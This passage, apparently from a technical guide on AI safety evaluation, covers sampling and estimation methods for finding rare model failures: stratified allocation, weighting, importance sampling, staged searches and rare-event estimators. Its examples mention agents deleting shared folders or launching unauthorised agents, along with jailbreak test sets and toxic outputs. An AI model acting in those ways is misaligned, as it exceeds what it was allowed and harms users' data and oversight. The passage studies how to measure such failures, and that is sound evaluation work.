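items from bin h. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, credits the basic work on this rule to the statistician Arthur Bowley in 1926. The evaluator needs no idea of where the failures are, but the chance of catching one of the four stays at about 18.6 percent.

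Equal allocation takes n/H items from each of H bins. The textbook chapter *Stratification* notes that this secures a minimum precision in every stratum but performs poorly for the population as a whole. With quantile bins on a single component, equal allocation is the same as proportional allocation because all the bins hold the same number of items.

The two rules differ when the evaluator samples from cells of unequal size. In the earlier invented table of 25 cells, 23 contain prompts, so the evaluator would take about 22 prompts from each. A prompt in a cell of 100 would have a 22 percent chance of being chosen, and one in the cell of 1,000 would have a 2 percent chance. If the four failures shared a cell of 100, the subset would include at least one of them about 63 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if they shared the cell of 1,000.

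An evaluator can produce a similar effect on one component by making the outer bins narrower and taking the same number of prompts from every bin. Suppose the two outer bins hold 100 prompts each, the eight bins between them hold 1,225 each, and the evaluator draws 50 prompts from each of the ten. Each prompt in the outer bins then has a 0.5 probability of being included, and every other prompt has a probability of about 0.04. The subset includes at least one of four failures 94 percent of the time if they are in the outer bins, and 15 percent of the time if they are in the inner bins.

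Under proportional allocation, narrower bins made almost no difference. They help here because the evaluator no longer takes the same share of every bin. But the cut points now determine how heavily the evaluator samples the ends, and the rule doesn't relate those points to the risk of failure.

### Neyman allocation

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, worked out which allocation gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of items. The answer, now called *Neyman allocation*, is

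n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_j S_j,

where S_h is the standard deviation of the results within bin h and the sum runs over all bins. The evaluator takes more from large bins and from bins where results vary. Aleksandr Tchuprow had derived the same rule in 1923, but according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, his paper came to light only after Neyman's had appeared.

For results that are either pass or fail, S_h is approximately √(P_h(1 − P_h)), where P_h is the failure rate in the bin. Suppose the evaluator expects a failure rate of 2 percent in the outer group and 0.01 percent in the inner group, or about five failures in all. Then N_h S_h is 200 × 0.14 = 28 for the outer group and 9,800 × 0.01 = 98 for the inner group. The outer group gets 28/126 of the 500 places, which is about 111, and the inner group gets 389. If four failures do lie in the outer group, the chance of catching at least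 one is

1 − (89/200)(88/199)(87/198)(86/197) = 96 percent.

If the expected rates are right, the standard error of the estimated failure rate also falls, from about 0.097 percentage points under proportional allocation to 0.052.

When failures are rare, S_h is close to the square root of the failure rate. The evaluator expects outer prompts to fail 200 times as often, so the rule samples them about 14 times as heavily. The square root also reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. If the evaluator had expected an outer failure rate of 0.5 percent, a quarter of the original guess, the outer group would have received 63 places, and the chance of catching one of four outer failures would still be 78 percent.

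*Stratification* also gives a version of the rule for items that differ in cost, which divides N_h S_h by the square root of the cost per item. If an agent episode costs 100 times as much as a chat prompt and their results are equally variable, the evaluator samples agent episodes at a tenth of the rate for chat prompts. This is efficient for estimating an overall failure rate, but it reduces the chance of finding a failure among the agent episodes.

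The main difficulty is that evaluators don't know S_h in advance, because it depends on results they have yet to collect. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls allocation based on the true values "oracle" allocation and notes that evaluators cannot use it directly. As a substitute, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much its answers to the same question differ in meaning, to decide how many questions to give a larger model. On a set of exam questions, this reduced the mean squared error to about 84 percent of what random sampling gave, and oracle allocation did about as well. The gain was therefore modest even with the true values, which fits the remark in *Stratification* that Neyman allocation usually improves precision only a little.

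Precision may also be the wrong target. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) treats a decision about a model update as a series of bets that accumulate evidence. Neyman allocation can be unlikely to select the prompts that most restrict how much the evaluator can safely bet. In one example, it selects such a prompt about a sixth as often as another prompt.

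### Keeping every extreme item

A *take-all group* is a set of items that the evaluator always includes. The idea comes from surveys of businesses, where a few very large firms account for much of the total and a sample that omitted one would give a poor estimate. *On the inclusion of large units in simple random sampling* (1979) cites Dalenius (1950) and Glasser (1962) for rules on how large a firm must be to enter the group. *On the stratification of skewed populations* (1988) added several sampled strata below that cutoff and chose the boundaries so that the survey would reach a given precision with as few units as possible.

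Neyman allocation sometimes leads to the same design. If the evaluator in the example expected an inner failure rate below about 0.002 percent, the formula would assign more than 200 places to the outer group. Since that group has only 200 prompts, the evaluator would run all of them and use the remaining places for the inner group.

In a business survey, statisticians know from existing records which firms are large, and a large firm adds more to the total than a small one. In a count of failures, however, an extreme prompt that fails adds one, like any other failing prompt. Keeping every extreme prompt therefore makes sense only if extreme prompts are more likely to fail or their failures would be especially serious.

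With 200 places for the outer group, 300 remain for the inner group. If all four failures are in the outer group, the evaluator is certain to include them. If none is, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (9,500/9,800)(9,499/9,799)(9,498/9,798)(9,497/9,797) = 11.7 percent,

down from 18.6 percent. Let p be the chance that all four failures are extreme, and suppose that otherwise none is. The take-all design then detects a failure with probability p + (1 − p) × 0.117, which exceeds 0.186 once p is above about 8 percent.

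Detection needs only one extreme failure, so the same threshold, about 7.8 percent, applies to the chance that at least one of the four failures is extreme. Four prompts scattered at random have exactly this chance of putting at least one in the outer group, since each has a 2 percent chance of landing there. If the failures are independent, the take-all design therefore does better whenever each has more than a 2 percent chance of being extreme. If the four are near-copies, so that they are either all extreme or all not, each needs a chance of about 8 percent, four times that of an ordinary prompt.

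### What a wrong guess costs

The table compares the designs when all four failures are in the outer group and when none is. The last two columns give the chance of catching at least one failure.

| Design | Taken from outer 200 | Taken from inner 9,800 | All four outer | None outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | 490 | 19% | 19% |
| Narrower outer bins, 50 from each bin | 100 | 400 | 94% | 15% |
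| Half proportional, half take-all | 105 | 395 | 95% | 15% |
| Neyman, with expected rates of 2% and 0.01% | 111 | 389 | 96% | 15% |
| Take-all | 200 | 300 | 100% | 12% |

The take-all design looks attractive for someone who only wants to find a failure, because it can raise the chance of detection by 81 percentage points and can lower it by at most 7. The possible loss is small because the outer group uses only 190 more runs than it would under proportional allocation. Favoring a much larger group would increase that loss. If all 500 runs went to the outermost 2,000 prompts, the evaluation would miss every failure among the other 8,000.

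Neyman advised caution about leaving districts with a small share of workers out of a survey of Polish workers. Districts with 5 percent workers could contain as many workers in total as districts with 60 percent, and those workers could have quite different family conditions. Similarly, an inner group of 9,800 prompts with a failure rate of 0.04 percent has about as many failures as an outer group of 200 with a rate of 2 percent, and the failures may be of a different kind.

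Neyman also warned that a wrong adjustment can make an estimate less precise than proportional allocation would. He thought proportional allocation was the best surveyors could do when they do not yet know which questions the sample will have to answer. Fogliato and colleagues observed the problem in their image experiments, where Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On one dataset, the predictions suggested that a group of images had almost no errors, so the rule took too few images from that group, where results varied considerably. Adjusting a stronger model's predictions to match observed accuracy prevented such losses. When failures are rare, the evaluator would have very few observations to base that adjustment on.

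Whether it is safe to take fewer items from a bin depends on the data. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses an automatic score to decide which items people should judge. On one dataset, human judgements did not vary within the five lowest-scoring bins, so evaluators could move judgements to other bins without losing anything. On another, people judged only 77 percent of the items in the highest-scoring bin positively, so they often disagreed with the score.

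A simple hedge is to average two designs. Rebecq and Merly-Alpa, in *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, study the rule

n_h = α × (proportional share) + (1 − α) × (share under another rule),

with α between 0 and 1. According to *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, α = ½ is often a good compromise between proportional and Neyman allocation. In the table, averaging proportional allocation with the take-all design recovers about half of the loss when the guess is wrong and gives up only five percentage points when it is right. Kim and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they concentrated their mathematics tests on error-prone versions of a problem. They kept drawing some versions from the original distribution, which put a limit on how much any single result could count.

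### Weighting the results

The usual way to correct the failure rate for unequal inclusion probabilities is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which divides each result by the item's inclusion probability:

(1/N) × Σ Z_i/π_i.

Here Z_i is 1 if item i fails and 0 if it passes, π_i is its inclusion probability, and the sum runs over the subset. Horvitz and Thompson published this estimator in 1952, and *Sample survey theory and methods* notes that Narain had proposed it in 1951.

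In the take-all design, each outer prompt has an inclusion probability of 1 and counts once. Each inner prompt has an inclusion probability of 300/9,800 and counts about 32.7 times. If the subset includes four failures, all on outer prompts, the weighted estimate is 4/10,000, or 0.04 percent, which is correct. The unweighted rate would be 0.8 percent.

Evaluators of AI agents already use such weights. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined security flaws in skills (add-on packages for agents) from two online marketplaces. One marketplace supplied 64.4 percent of all skills but only half of the sample, so each of its skills got a weight of 0.644/0.50 = 1.29. Skills from the other marketplace got 0.356/0.50 = 0.71. The study also oversampled skills with bundled scripts, which make up 11.5 percent of the total, and corrected for this the same way.

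Weighting removes the bias but leaves some uncertainty, which increases if the guess about where the failures are is wrong. If all four failures are in the outer group, the take-all design gives an exact estimate. If all four are in the inner group, its standard error is 0.113 percentage points, compared with 0.087 for simple random sampling. Most subsets would then give an estimate of zero, and a subset with one failure would give 0.33 percent, eight times the true rate.

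The correction also requires every item to have some chance of inclusion, because weighting cannot make up for a bin from which the evaluator took nothing. If two of the four failures lie in such a bin, the weighted estimate will average 0.02 percent, half the true rate, and the evaluator will not be able to tell from the results that it is too low.

Fogliato and colleagues also describe a *difference estimator*, which starts from predicted results for the full set and uses the subset to correct them. This works well when the predictions are accurate, but it helps little when failures are rare, because a prompt that fails despite a predicted failure probability of 2 percent adds 0.98/π_i to the correction, nearly as much as the 1/π_i it would add without the prediction.

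### Grouping by harm, severity or risk

Allocation rules work with any strata, including the kind of harm each prompt tests. Evaluators usually know this because they wrote or selected the prompt for that purpose, and it is often more useful than the prompt's position on a component. If an evaluation set covers 20 kinds of harm and one of them has only 50 prompts, proportional allocation at δ = 0.05 would include two or three of those prompts, while equal allocation would include 25. With 25, the evaluator could say something about that kind of harm separately.

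Severity is a good basis for a take-all group. Suppose that in 150 of the 10,000 tasks, a failure could destroy data or launch unauthorised agents. The evaluator can include all 150 in the subset, even if they fail no more often than the rest. That leaves 350 places for the other 9,850 tasks, and the chance of catching at least one of four failures among those falls to 13.5 percent. The evaluator needs no theory about components, but has to judge in advance what a failure on each task could lead to.

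A *risk score* is a prediction of how likely an item is to fail, made with little compute, for example by a small classifier. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how a content platform uses these scores to estimate how often people see posts that break its rules. The platform makes risky posts more likely to enter a daily sample, then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its selection probability. It uses the score to help choose which posts to review, not to decide whether they break a rule. Posts without a score receive a typical value, such as the day's median, so that new material can still enter the sample. Relying heavily on the score brings more violations into the sample, but it can make the estimate as uncertain as one from a much smaller sample when a few posts have very high scores.

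The best use of a risk score depends on the goal. Suppose each of the four failures in the running example had a 25 percent chance of being in the top tenth by risk score, which would make the score as informative as Broadwater and Broadwater's best ranking was for Qwen. Neyman allocation would then take about 81 prompts from the top tenth instead of 50. This would reduce the variance of the estimated rate by only about 4 percent and raise the chance of catching a failure from 18.6 to about 20 percent. An evaluator who only wanted to find a failure could raise that chance to about 42 percent by taking all 500 prompts from the top tenth. But this subset would give no information about the other 9,000 prompts, which would be expected to contain three quarters of the failures.

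Scores also tend to make better strata than embeddings. In the image experiments by Fogliato and colleagues, this was generally true even when the scores and embeddings came from the same model. A principal component is even further removed from the outcome, because its calculation uses no information about failures.

### Stratified importance sampling

*Importance sampling* does not use bins. The evaluator gives each item its own chance of selection, usually based on a risk score, and weights the results to correct for the unequal chances. The same method can help with unlikely responses to a given prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 responses chosen by importance sampling gave estimates of harm close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones for most of the requests tested. Testing a prompt this way takes fewer responses, but the evaluator still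 has to decide which prompts to test.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined importance sampling with strata. Their method, which they call SIS, first divides the items into strata and gives each a proportional share of the budget, because the variances that Neyman allocation needs are unknown. Within each stratum, items with higher risk scores are more likely to be drawn. The estimated failure rate is

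Σ_j (N_j/N) × (1/n_j) × Σ_i Z_i/(N_j q_i),

where the outer sum runs over strata, the inner sum over the n_j draws from stratum j, and q_i is the chance of picking item i on any one draw. In a stratum of 1,000 items, an item with q_i = 0.01 is ten times as likely to be picked as it would be at random, so a failure on it counts a tenth as much.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on classifiers, where a failure is a wrong prediction. The table gives each design's relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the design. A value of 6 means random sampling would need roughly six times as many labelled items for the same precision.

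| Dataset and number of labels | Failure rate | Strata only | Importance sampling only | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data, 500 | 0.44% | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data, 2,500 | 0.44% | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 100 | 0.99% | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 2.46% | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (pen-based recognition), 40 | 3.78% | 1.30 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
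| CIFAR10 (photographs), 200 | 18.83% | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit default, 500 | 18.88% | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains were largest on the two datasets with the lowest failure rates, where risk scores helped much more than strata did. On the breast cancer data, the risk score was so poor that importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling, but SIS did better than both. Some of the smaller gains are less reliable than they look. For credit default, the efficiency of 1.42 came from the best of the eight budgets tested, and with 600 labels SIS had an efficiency of 0.87, worse than random sampling.

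The digits test comes closest to PCA-QS, because its strata combine quantile bins on the second principal component with bins on the classifier's confidence. These strata alone gave efficiencies of 1.20 to 1.30, while importance sampling based on confidence gave 1.65 to 2.28. Adding the strata to importance sampling produced small gains with 40 and 60 labels, well within the margin of error. With 80 labels, the combination (SIS) did worse than importance sampling alone, at 1.13 against 1.65. The paper's main table gives 2.20 against 3.44 for 80 labels with somewhat different settings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but importance sampling alone did better in both.

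Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also state a condition under which SIS is at least as precise as plain importance sampling. Their proof treats the average weighted result in each stratum as that stratum's failure rate. This is correct only if importance sampling draws from every stratum in proportion to its size, in which case SIS is never less precise. Otherwise, SIS can be much less precise, because its proportional shares prevent the evaluator from giving more runs to a risky stratum.

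In the running example, suppose a risk score makes every outer prompt 49 times as likely to be picked as an inner one, and all four failures are in the outer group. Importance sampling takes half of its 500 draws from the outer group, catches at least one failure 99 percent of the time and has a standard error of 0.018 percentage points. SIS with the outer and inner groups as its strata takes only ten draws from the outer group, catches at least one failure 18 percent of the time and has a standard error of 0.089 points. An evaluator who uses SIS to look for rare failures should therefore avoid strata that separate risky items from safe ones, or give the risky strata more than their proportional share of draws.

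Designs that update the score as results come in can be even more efficient. With 1,400 labels on MNIST, an adaptive form of importance sampling had an efficiency of 12.8, compared with 9.3 for SIS. But with 100 labels, SIS with a sharper score reached 14.4 and the adaptive method 10.3. *TS-Neyman* (2026) also warns that relying too heavily on early results can lead to taking too many items from strata whose variance looks large only by chance.

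## Searching in stages instead of fixing the subset in advance

PCA-QS and most of the designs above choose the whole subset before the main evaluation begins. Ling and colleagues distinguish these methods from adaptive ones, in which the evaluator uses early results to choose what to test next. An evaluator can choose a fixed subset using the text of the prompts, the failures of older models and even preliminary signals that take little compute, such as the tested model's confidence scores. But the subset doesn't change based on what the model does during the main evaluation. If, in the first 50 runs, the model fails on a request to delete a shared folder, the other 450 runs go ahead as planned, even if 30 similar requests lie outside the subset.

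In a staged search, the evaluator first runs a broad sample of prompts, then uses the remaining runs where failures seem more likely. Suppose that 40 of 10,000 prompts fail on every run and that all 40 belong to a group of 200 similar prompts. A random subset of 500 contains two of the 40 on average. A staged search might start with 250 random prompts, which have a 64 percent chance of including at least one failure. If they include one, the evaluator runs the rest of the group and finds all 40. If all 250 pass, the evaluator draws another 250 at random. This search finds about 26 of the 40 failures on average, with at most 500 runs.

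However, the chance of finding at least one failure is 87 percent with either design, because the first failure always comes from a random draw and the stages only change what happens after it. With four failing prompts instead of 40, the first 250 runs would include at least one only 9.6 percent of the time, and the overall chance of finding one would be 18.6 percent with either design. To improve on that, the evaluator needs a signal that appears before the first failure, such as a risk score or partial marks for near misses.

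### More prompts or more responses per prompt

When failing prompts fail only some of the time, the evaluator also has to decide how many responses to collect for each prompt. Suppose that four of the 10,000 prompts can produce the failure, each in 2 percent of responses, and that the budget covers 5,000 responses. If the evaluator runs n of the N prompts r times each, the chance that a particular failing prompt enters the subset and shows at least one failure is

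(n/N) × (1 − (1 − q)^r),

where q is the per-response failure probability. For 500 prompts run ten times each, this is 0.05 × 0.183, or 0.0091, and the chance of seeing a failure from any of the four is 3.6 percent. For 5,000 prompts run once each, it is 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, and the detection probability is 3.9 percent.

The advantage of breadth is small here but grows quickly when failing prompts fail more often:

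| Per-response failure probability | 5,000 prompts once | 500 prompts ten times | 50 prompts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 19% | 12% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 94% | 19% | 2.0% |

Spreading responses as evenly as possible across the prompts is always best when nothing distinguishes the prompts and every response takes the same resources. To prove this, take any plan that gives prompt A at least two more responses than prompt B, and move one response from A to B. Let a and b be their original numbers of responses. If neither is a failing prompt, the move changes nothing. If both are, the chance that all their responses pass is (1 − q)^(a+b), which stays the same because it depends only on the total.

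In the remaining case, exactly one of them is a failing prompt, and A and B are equally likely to be the one. If it is B, the extra response raises the chance of seeing its failure by q(1 − q)^b, because the response matters only when the first b have passed. If it is A, the lost response lowers the chance by q(1 − q)^(a−1). Since a − 1 is greater than b, the gain is larger than the loss. The evaluator can keep moving responses this way until no two prompts differ by more than one response. So when there are fewer responses than prompts, the best plan is to run as many different prompts as possible, once each.

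### When repeats pay

The proof no longer applies once the evaluator knows that some prompts are more likely to fail. Suppose a ranking selects prompts that are three times as likely as the rest to be failing prompts, roughly what Broadwater and Broadwater achieved for Qwen. If failing prompts fail in 2 percent of responses, a 55th response to a selected prompt is still worth more than a first response to any other. If they fail half the time, the evaluator should stop repeating a selected prompt after the second response. A staged search therefore tests broadly at first and repeats prompts later, when the evaluator has some idea which ones are worth repeating.

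Repeating a prompt can also take fewer resources than running a new one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), which concerns training, notes that a language model can process a prompt once and reuse that work for additional responses. For an agent, setting up the test environment may take more resources than processing the prompt. If preparing a new prompt and generating a response each take one unit, a budget of 10,000 units allows 5,000 prompts with one response each or 909 prompts with ten. If four prompts in the pool each fail 2 percent of the time, the probability of detecting a failure is 3.9 percent with 5,000 prompts and 6.5 percent with 909.

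An evaluator can also run out of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to use a fixed number of calls on a set of exam questions. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that first added new questions and then reworded prompts. A plan that only added questions stopped improving once it had used them all.

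Repeated runs can also show how precise a score is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the same average as the full plan, but the evaluator can't tell from one run that the others would agree. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran every task once and repeated a random 220, for 1,100 runs in total. If the paired runs rarely disagree, the confidence interval can be narrower. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs drawn at random from the full plan, with a median reduction of 30.6 percent.

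This helps more with average scores than with rare failures. Even if all 220 pairs agree, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1.4 percent of such pairs would disagree. A failure on 0.04 percent of items is well below that limit.

Rules for stopping early have a similar weakness. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure probability settle after about 20 to 50 responses, and suggests stopping once they do. But a prompt that fails 2 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of passing 50 times in a row, in which case its estimate would look settled at zero.

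Adaptive rules can also leave many prompts untried without the evaluator intending it. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a rule that picks each next prompt according to how uncertain its result is. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts for testing a model's safeguards, the rule had tried only 26 percent of the prompts after collecting as many responses as there were prompts. It needed up to four times as many responses to try them all. Someone looking for rare failures should set aside enough of the budget to run the broad stage first.

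### Learning which inputs fail

Kim and colleagues tested a search that learns from failures over several rounds. They used nine templates for school mathematics problems, with blanks for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. The three small models' failures often depended on the value in a single blank, while names and places made little difference. On the juggling question described earlier, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures came from versions with one particular fraction. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 86 percent of failures on a question about mixing sugar and water came from versions in which the water part of the ratio was 1. In the printed example, the model converts cups of water into teaspoons, which the question does not call for. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81 percent of failures on a question about harvesting fruit came from versions in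 which the field's area was 35.

Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*, a general technique for estimating the probability of rare events, to find such values without testing every version. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of versions. In the first round, every value of every blank is equally likely.
2. Collect K responses to each version and take the majority answer. If that answer is wrong, or there is a tie, the version counts as a failure.
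3. For each blank, calculate the share of failures that each value accounts for. Weight every failure by its original probability of being drawn divided by its current probability, so that values do not gain credit just because the search already favours them.
4. Move the drawing probabilities a tenth of the way towards these shares. If the batch contained no failures, leave them as they are.
5. After ten rounds, mix the learned probabilities with the original ones and estimate the overall failure rate, using inverse-probability weights to correct for the uneven draw.

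In the juggling question, the fraction of blue balls can take 31 values, so 2/7 starts with a probability of 3.2 percent. If 82 percent of the first round's failures have this value, its probability rises to 0.1 × 82 + 0.9 × 3.2, or about 11 percent. After ten rounds with the same share, it reaches about 55 percent. Mixing nine parts of the learned distribution with one part of the original lowers it to 49 percent. The final sample then contains 2/7 about 15 times as often as a random sample would. If the other blanks remain evenly distributed, each failure with 2/7 counts about a fifteenth as much.

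The savings varied widely. The table shows how many times more versions random sampling needed to reach an equally narrow confidence interval, with one tenth of the original distribution mixed in.

| Model and question | Failure rate with 16 votes | Gain with 4 votes | Gain with 8 votes | Gain with 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.095% | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156.22 |
| Qwen, fish attached to a dolphin | 0.061% | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.41 |
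| Gemini, popcorn | 2.59% | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The gain of 156 is an outlier. No other pair of model and question had a gain above about 17, and many gains were between 1 and 5. The method helps most when failures are rare and concentrated, and hardly at all when they are common and scattered, as on the popcorn question.

Majority voting accounts for much of the method's success, because the errors that remain after voting are consistent and so easier to learn. On the fruit question, going from 4 votes to 16 cut Gemini's failure rate from 0.87 to 0.095 percent and raised the gain from almost nothing to 156. But a safety evaluator usually cares about a single bad response even if the other 15 are fine, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well without voting.

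Kim and colleagues also calculate their gains by counting one inference per version, however many votes it takes, which understates the number of responses a search needs. Random sampling needs the same votes, so the comparison with it is unaffected, but a search with ten rounds of 500 versions, their smallest setting, takes 80,000 responses at 16 votes each. They also simulated the searches by redrawing from stored responses and reported the best combinations of batch size and final sample size, which an evaluator who runs the search once would not know in advance.

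For the rarest failures, the biggest obstacle is that the evaluator has nothing to learn from until a failure appears. At the running example's failure rate of 0.04 percent, a batch of 500 versions contains no failures 82 percent of the time. In about 14 percent of searches, all ten batches would be free of failures, and the evaluator would have used 5,000 runs on what amounts to random sampling. Kim and colleagues left out nine of their 27 model-question pairs because 100,000 versions had produced no failures. Larger batches would help. A graded score would also help, because the evaluator could move the probabilities towards the worst-scoring responses before any of them counted as a failure.

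Applying the method to a safety evaluation would require prompts with blanks for details such as the tool an agent uses, the type of file it handles and the wording of the user's permission. The search adjusts each blank separately, so it is less efficient when a failure requires a particular combination, such as a specific tool and wording. It would still draw that combination more often than random sampling would, along with many harmless prompts that contain only one of the two.

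### Rare responses to a single prompt

Once a search has identified a suspicious prompt, the evaluator may want to know how often the model fails on it. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, a direct count would need about a million responses to collect ten failures. Two methods published in October 2026 are designed to estimate the failure rate from fewer responses.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a method that needs two versions of a model, one from before the safety training that made the failure rare (M) and one from after it (N). In the main example, the training teaches Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens using a function that always takes the same time. The failure is using an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal information about the secret.

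A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each possible next token has a probability. The *amplify* step reverses the change that training made to these probabilities:

log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values go beyond the earlier model, to a model that fails more often than either.

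The *locate* step chooses the value of α. If α is too small, failures are still rare, and if it is too large, nearly every response fails and the evaluator can learn little about the original models from the failure rate. The evaluator generates a modest number of responses at each of several values of α and, without grading them, measures the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from M. The pattern of these measurements indicates where the logarithm of the failure rate should still rise roughly linearly, and the evaluator picks a point near the end of that range.

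For the *estimate* step, the evaluator grades 1,024 new responses at the chosen point. In the main example, this was α = 4.5, and 124 responses failed, or 12 percent. The evaluator also needs to know how steeply the failure rate falls as α decreases. The token probabilities of the failing responses supply this slope, because they reveal how quickly each response would become less likely. The estimated failure rate at another value β is then

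P(β) = P(α*) × exp((β − α*)s),

where α* is the chosen point and s the slope. The extrapolation is long. From 4.5 down to −1 is 5.5 units, so an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of three.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts. Thirty-seven were within a factor of three, including some for failure rates of a few in 100,000, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. In a related set of 49 targets, they took only 1,024 ordinary responses per target and found no failures for 30 of the targets.

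The estimates were least accurate for longer pieces of code, where a failure can take several forms. One was five times too high and another about eight times too low. In the direct count for the low estimate, all eight failures were programs that loaded a file safely but did not catch an error, so they failed the benchmark's security test without being shown to be unsafe. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling on the same amplified responses. This could be far less accurate when the amplified model rarely wrote the kind of failure that the real model produced, and one such estimate was almost 80 times too low.

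The evidence covers one model and short coding tasks, and the main comparison includes only targets for which a direct count had found at least five failures. The method sometimes gives no estimate. It also requires the full token probabilities of both versions of the model, which a developer has but an outside evaluator often does not. Because it works by undoing a particular round of training, it suits failures that this training suppressed, not those that the training left untouched or that nobody has thought to define.

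In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and intervene while it generates responses. The evaluator starts many responses at once, pauses them at intervals and sorts them into bins by how likely they seem to end in a failure. The evaluator then copies responses in sparse bins and drops some from crowded ones, so that each occupied bin has about the same number, and adjusts the responses' weights to keep each bin's total weight the same.

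Suppose that 1,000 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.001, and that 990 fall in a harmless-looking bin and 10 in a risky one. After the adjustment, each bin has 500. The 500 in the risky bin still have a total weight of 0.01, or 0.00002 each. If 50 of them end in failure and no other responses do, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1 percent. The adjustment applies equal allocation to unfinished responses, and the estimate is correct on average however the evaluator draws the bins.

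The choice of bins still affects precision. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model on a prompt that it continued with a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000, an estimate based on roughly a million direct responses, of which about 13 were toxic. With 14,336 responses per run, the best version of their method was about as precise as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many responses. It sorted the early text by the model's internal activity and the later text by a toxicity score. Using the toxicity score throughout made the method less precise than direct sampling, because a story's opening gives little indication of how it will end. Random bins were even less precise, and 91 percent of those runs found no toxic story.

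Over 40 runs, the best version's average estimate was within 4 percent of the reference, but the standard deviation was about 1.6 times the average, so single runs were unreliable. Evaluators can reuse the responses if they later broaden the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold. At the lowest threshold, the versions that used the model's internal activity were within about 2 percent of the reference, while two methods that had steered the model towards the original failure were off by about 60 percent. The best version needs access to the model's internals, and each of these estimates is for a single prompt.

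Neither method can replace the search for prompts. Grading 1,024 responses for each of 10,000 prompts would require more than ten million grades. The formulas in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* allow a mixture of prompts, but Reichherzer and colleagues tested only fixed prompts.

### Active testing

*Active testing* uses a second model, called a surrogate, to choose which items to label, then weights the results to estimate the average score on the full set. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* to estimate the average loss of language models on text classification. It typically reduced the estimation error by 25 to 50 percent compared with random sampling, even with surrogates much smaller than the model being tested. Berrada and colleagues traced one poor result to a large number of wrong labels in the dataset.

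The approach does not transfer easily to longer answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* reports that two adaptations of it did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. When the surrogate was confident about an item that was difficult for the tested model, the item was unlikely to be chosen and got a very large weight if it was. An item that causes a rare failure in the tested model but not in the surrogate fits this description. The paper's stratified method avoided these very large weights and saved 22.9 percent of the labels on average, but it too was designed to estimate an average more precisely.

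### What adaptation costs

The most obvious drawback of an adaptive search is that it takes longer. An evaluator can run a fixed subset in parallel, but each round of an adaptive search has to wait for the one before. If an agent episode takes six hours, ten rounds take at least 60 hours and two rounds take at least 12, however many machines are available. Berrada and colleagues reduced this delay by setting up the surrogate once, from a small random sample, instead of retraining it after every new label.

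Adaptive searches also test different models on different prompts, so the models' raw failure rates are not comparable. If one model fails early on a deletion task, its second stage will be full of deletion tasks, while another model's second stage may focus on something else. A simple remedy is to give every model the same random prompts in the first stage and compare the models on those, although 250 shared prompts provide very little evidence about differences in rare failures.

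To estimate a rate from the whole search, the evaluator must record each item's probability of selection when it is drawn, including for items that pass. Ling and colleagues also stress the need for complete logs. In the juggling example, an evaluator who lost these probabilities would count failures with the favoured fraction about 15 times too heavily. The list of tested items isn't enough to reconstruct the probabilities, because they changed from round to round. If a person chose the second-stage prompts by hand, there may be no probabilities to record, and the evaluator can then estimate the rate only from the random first stage.

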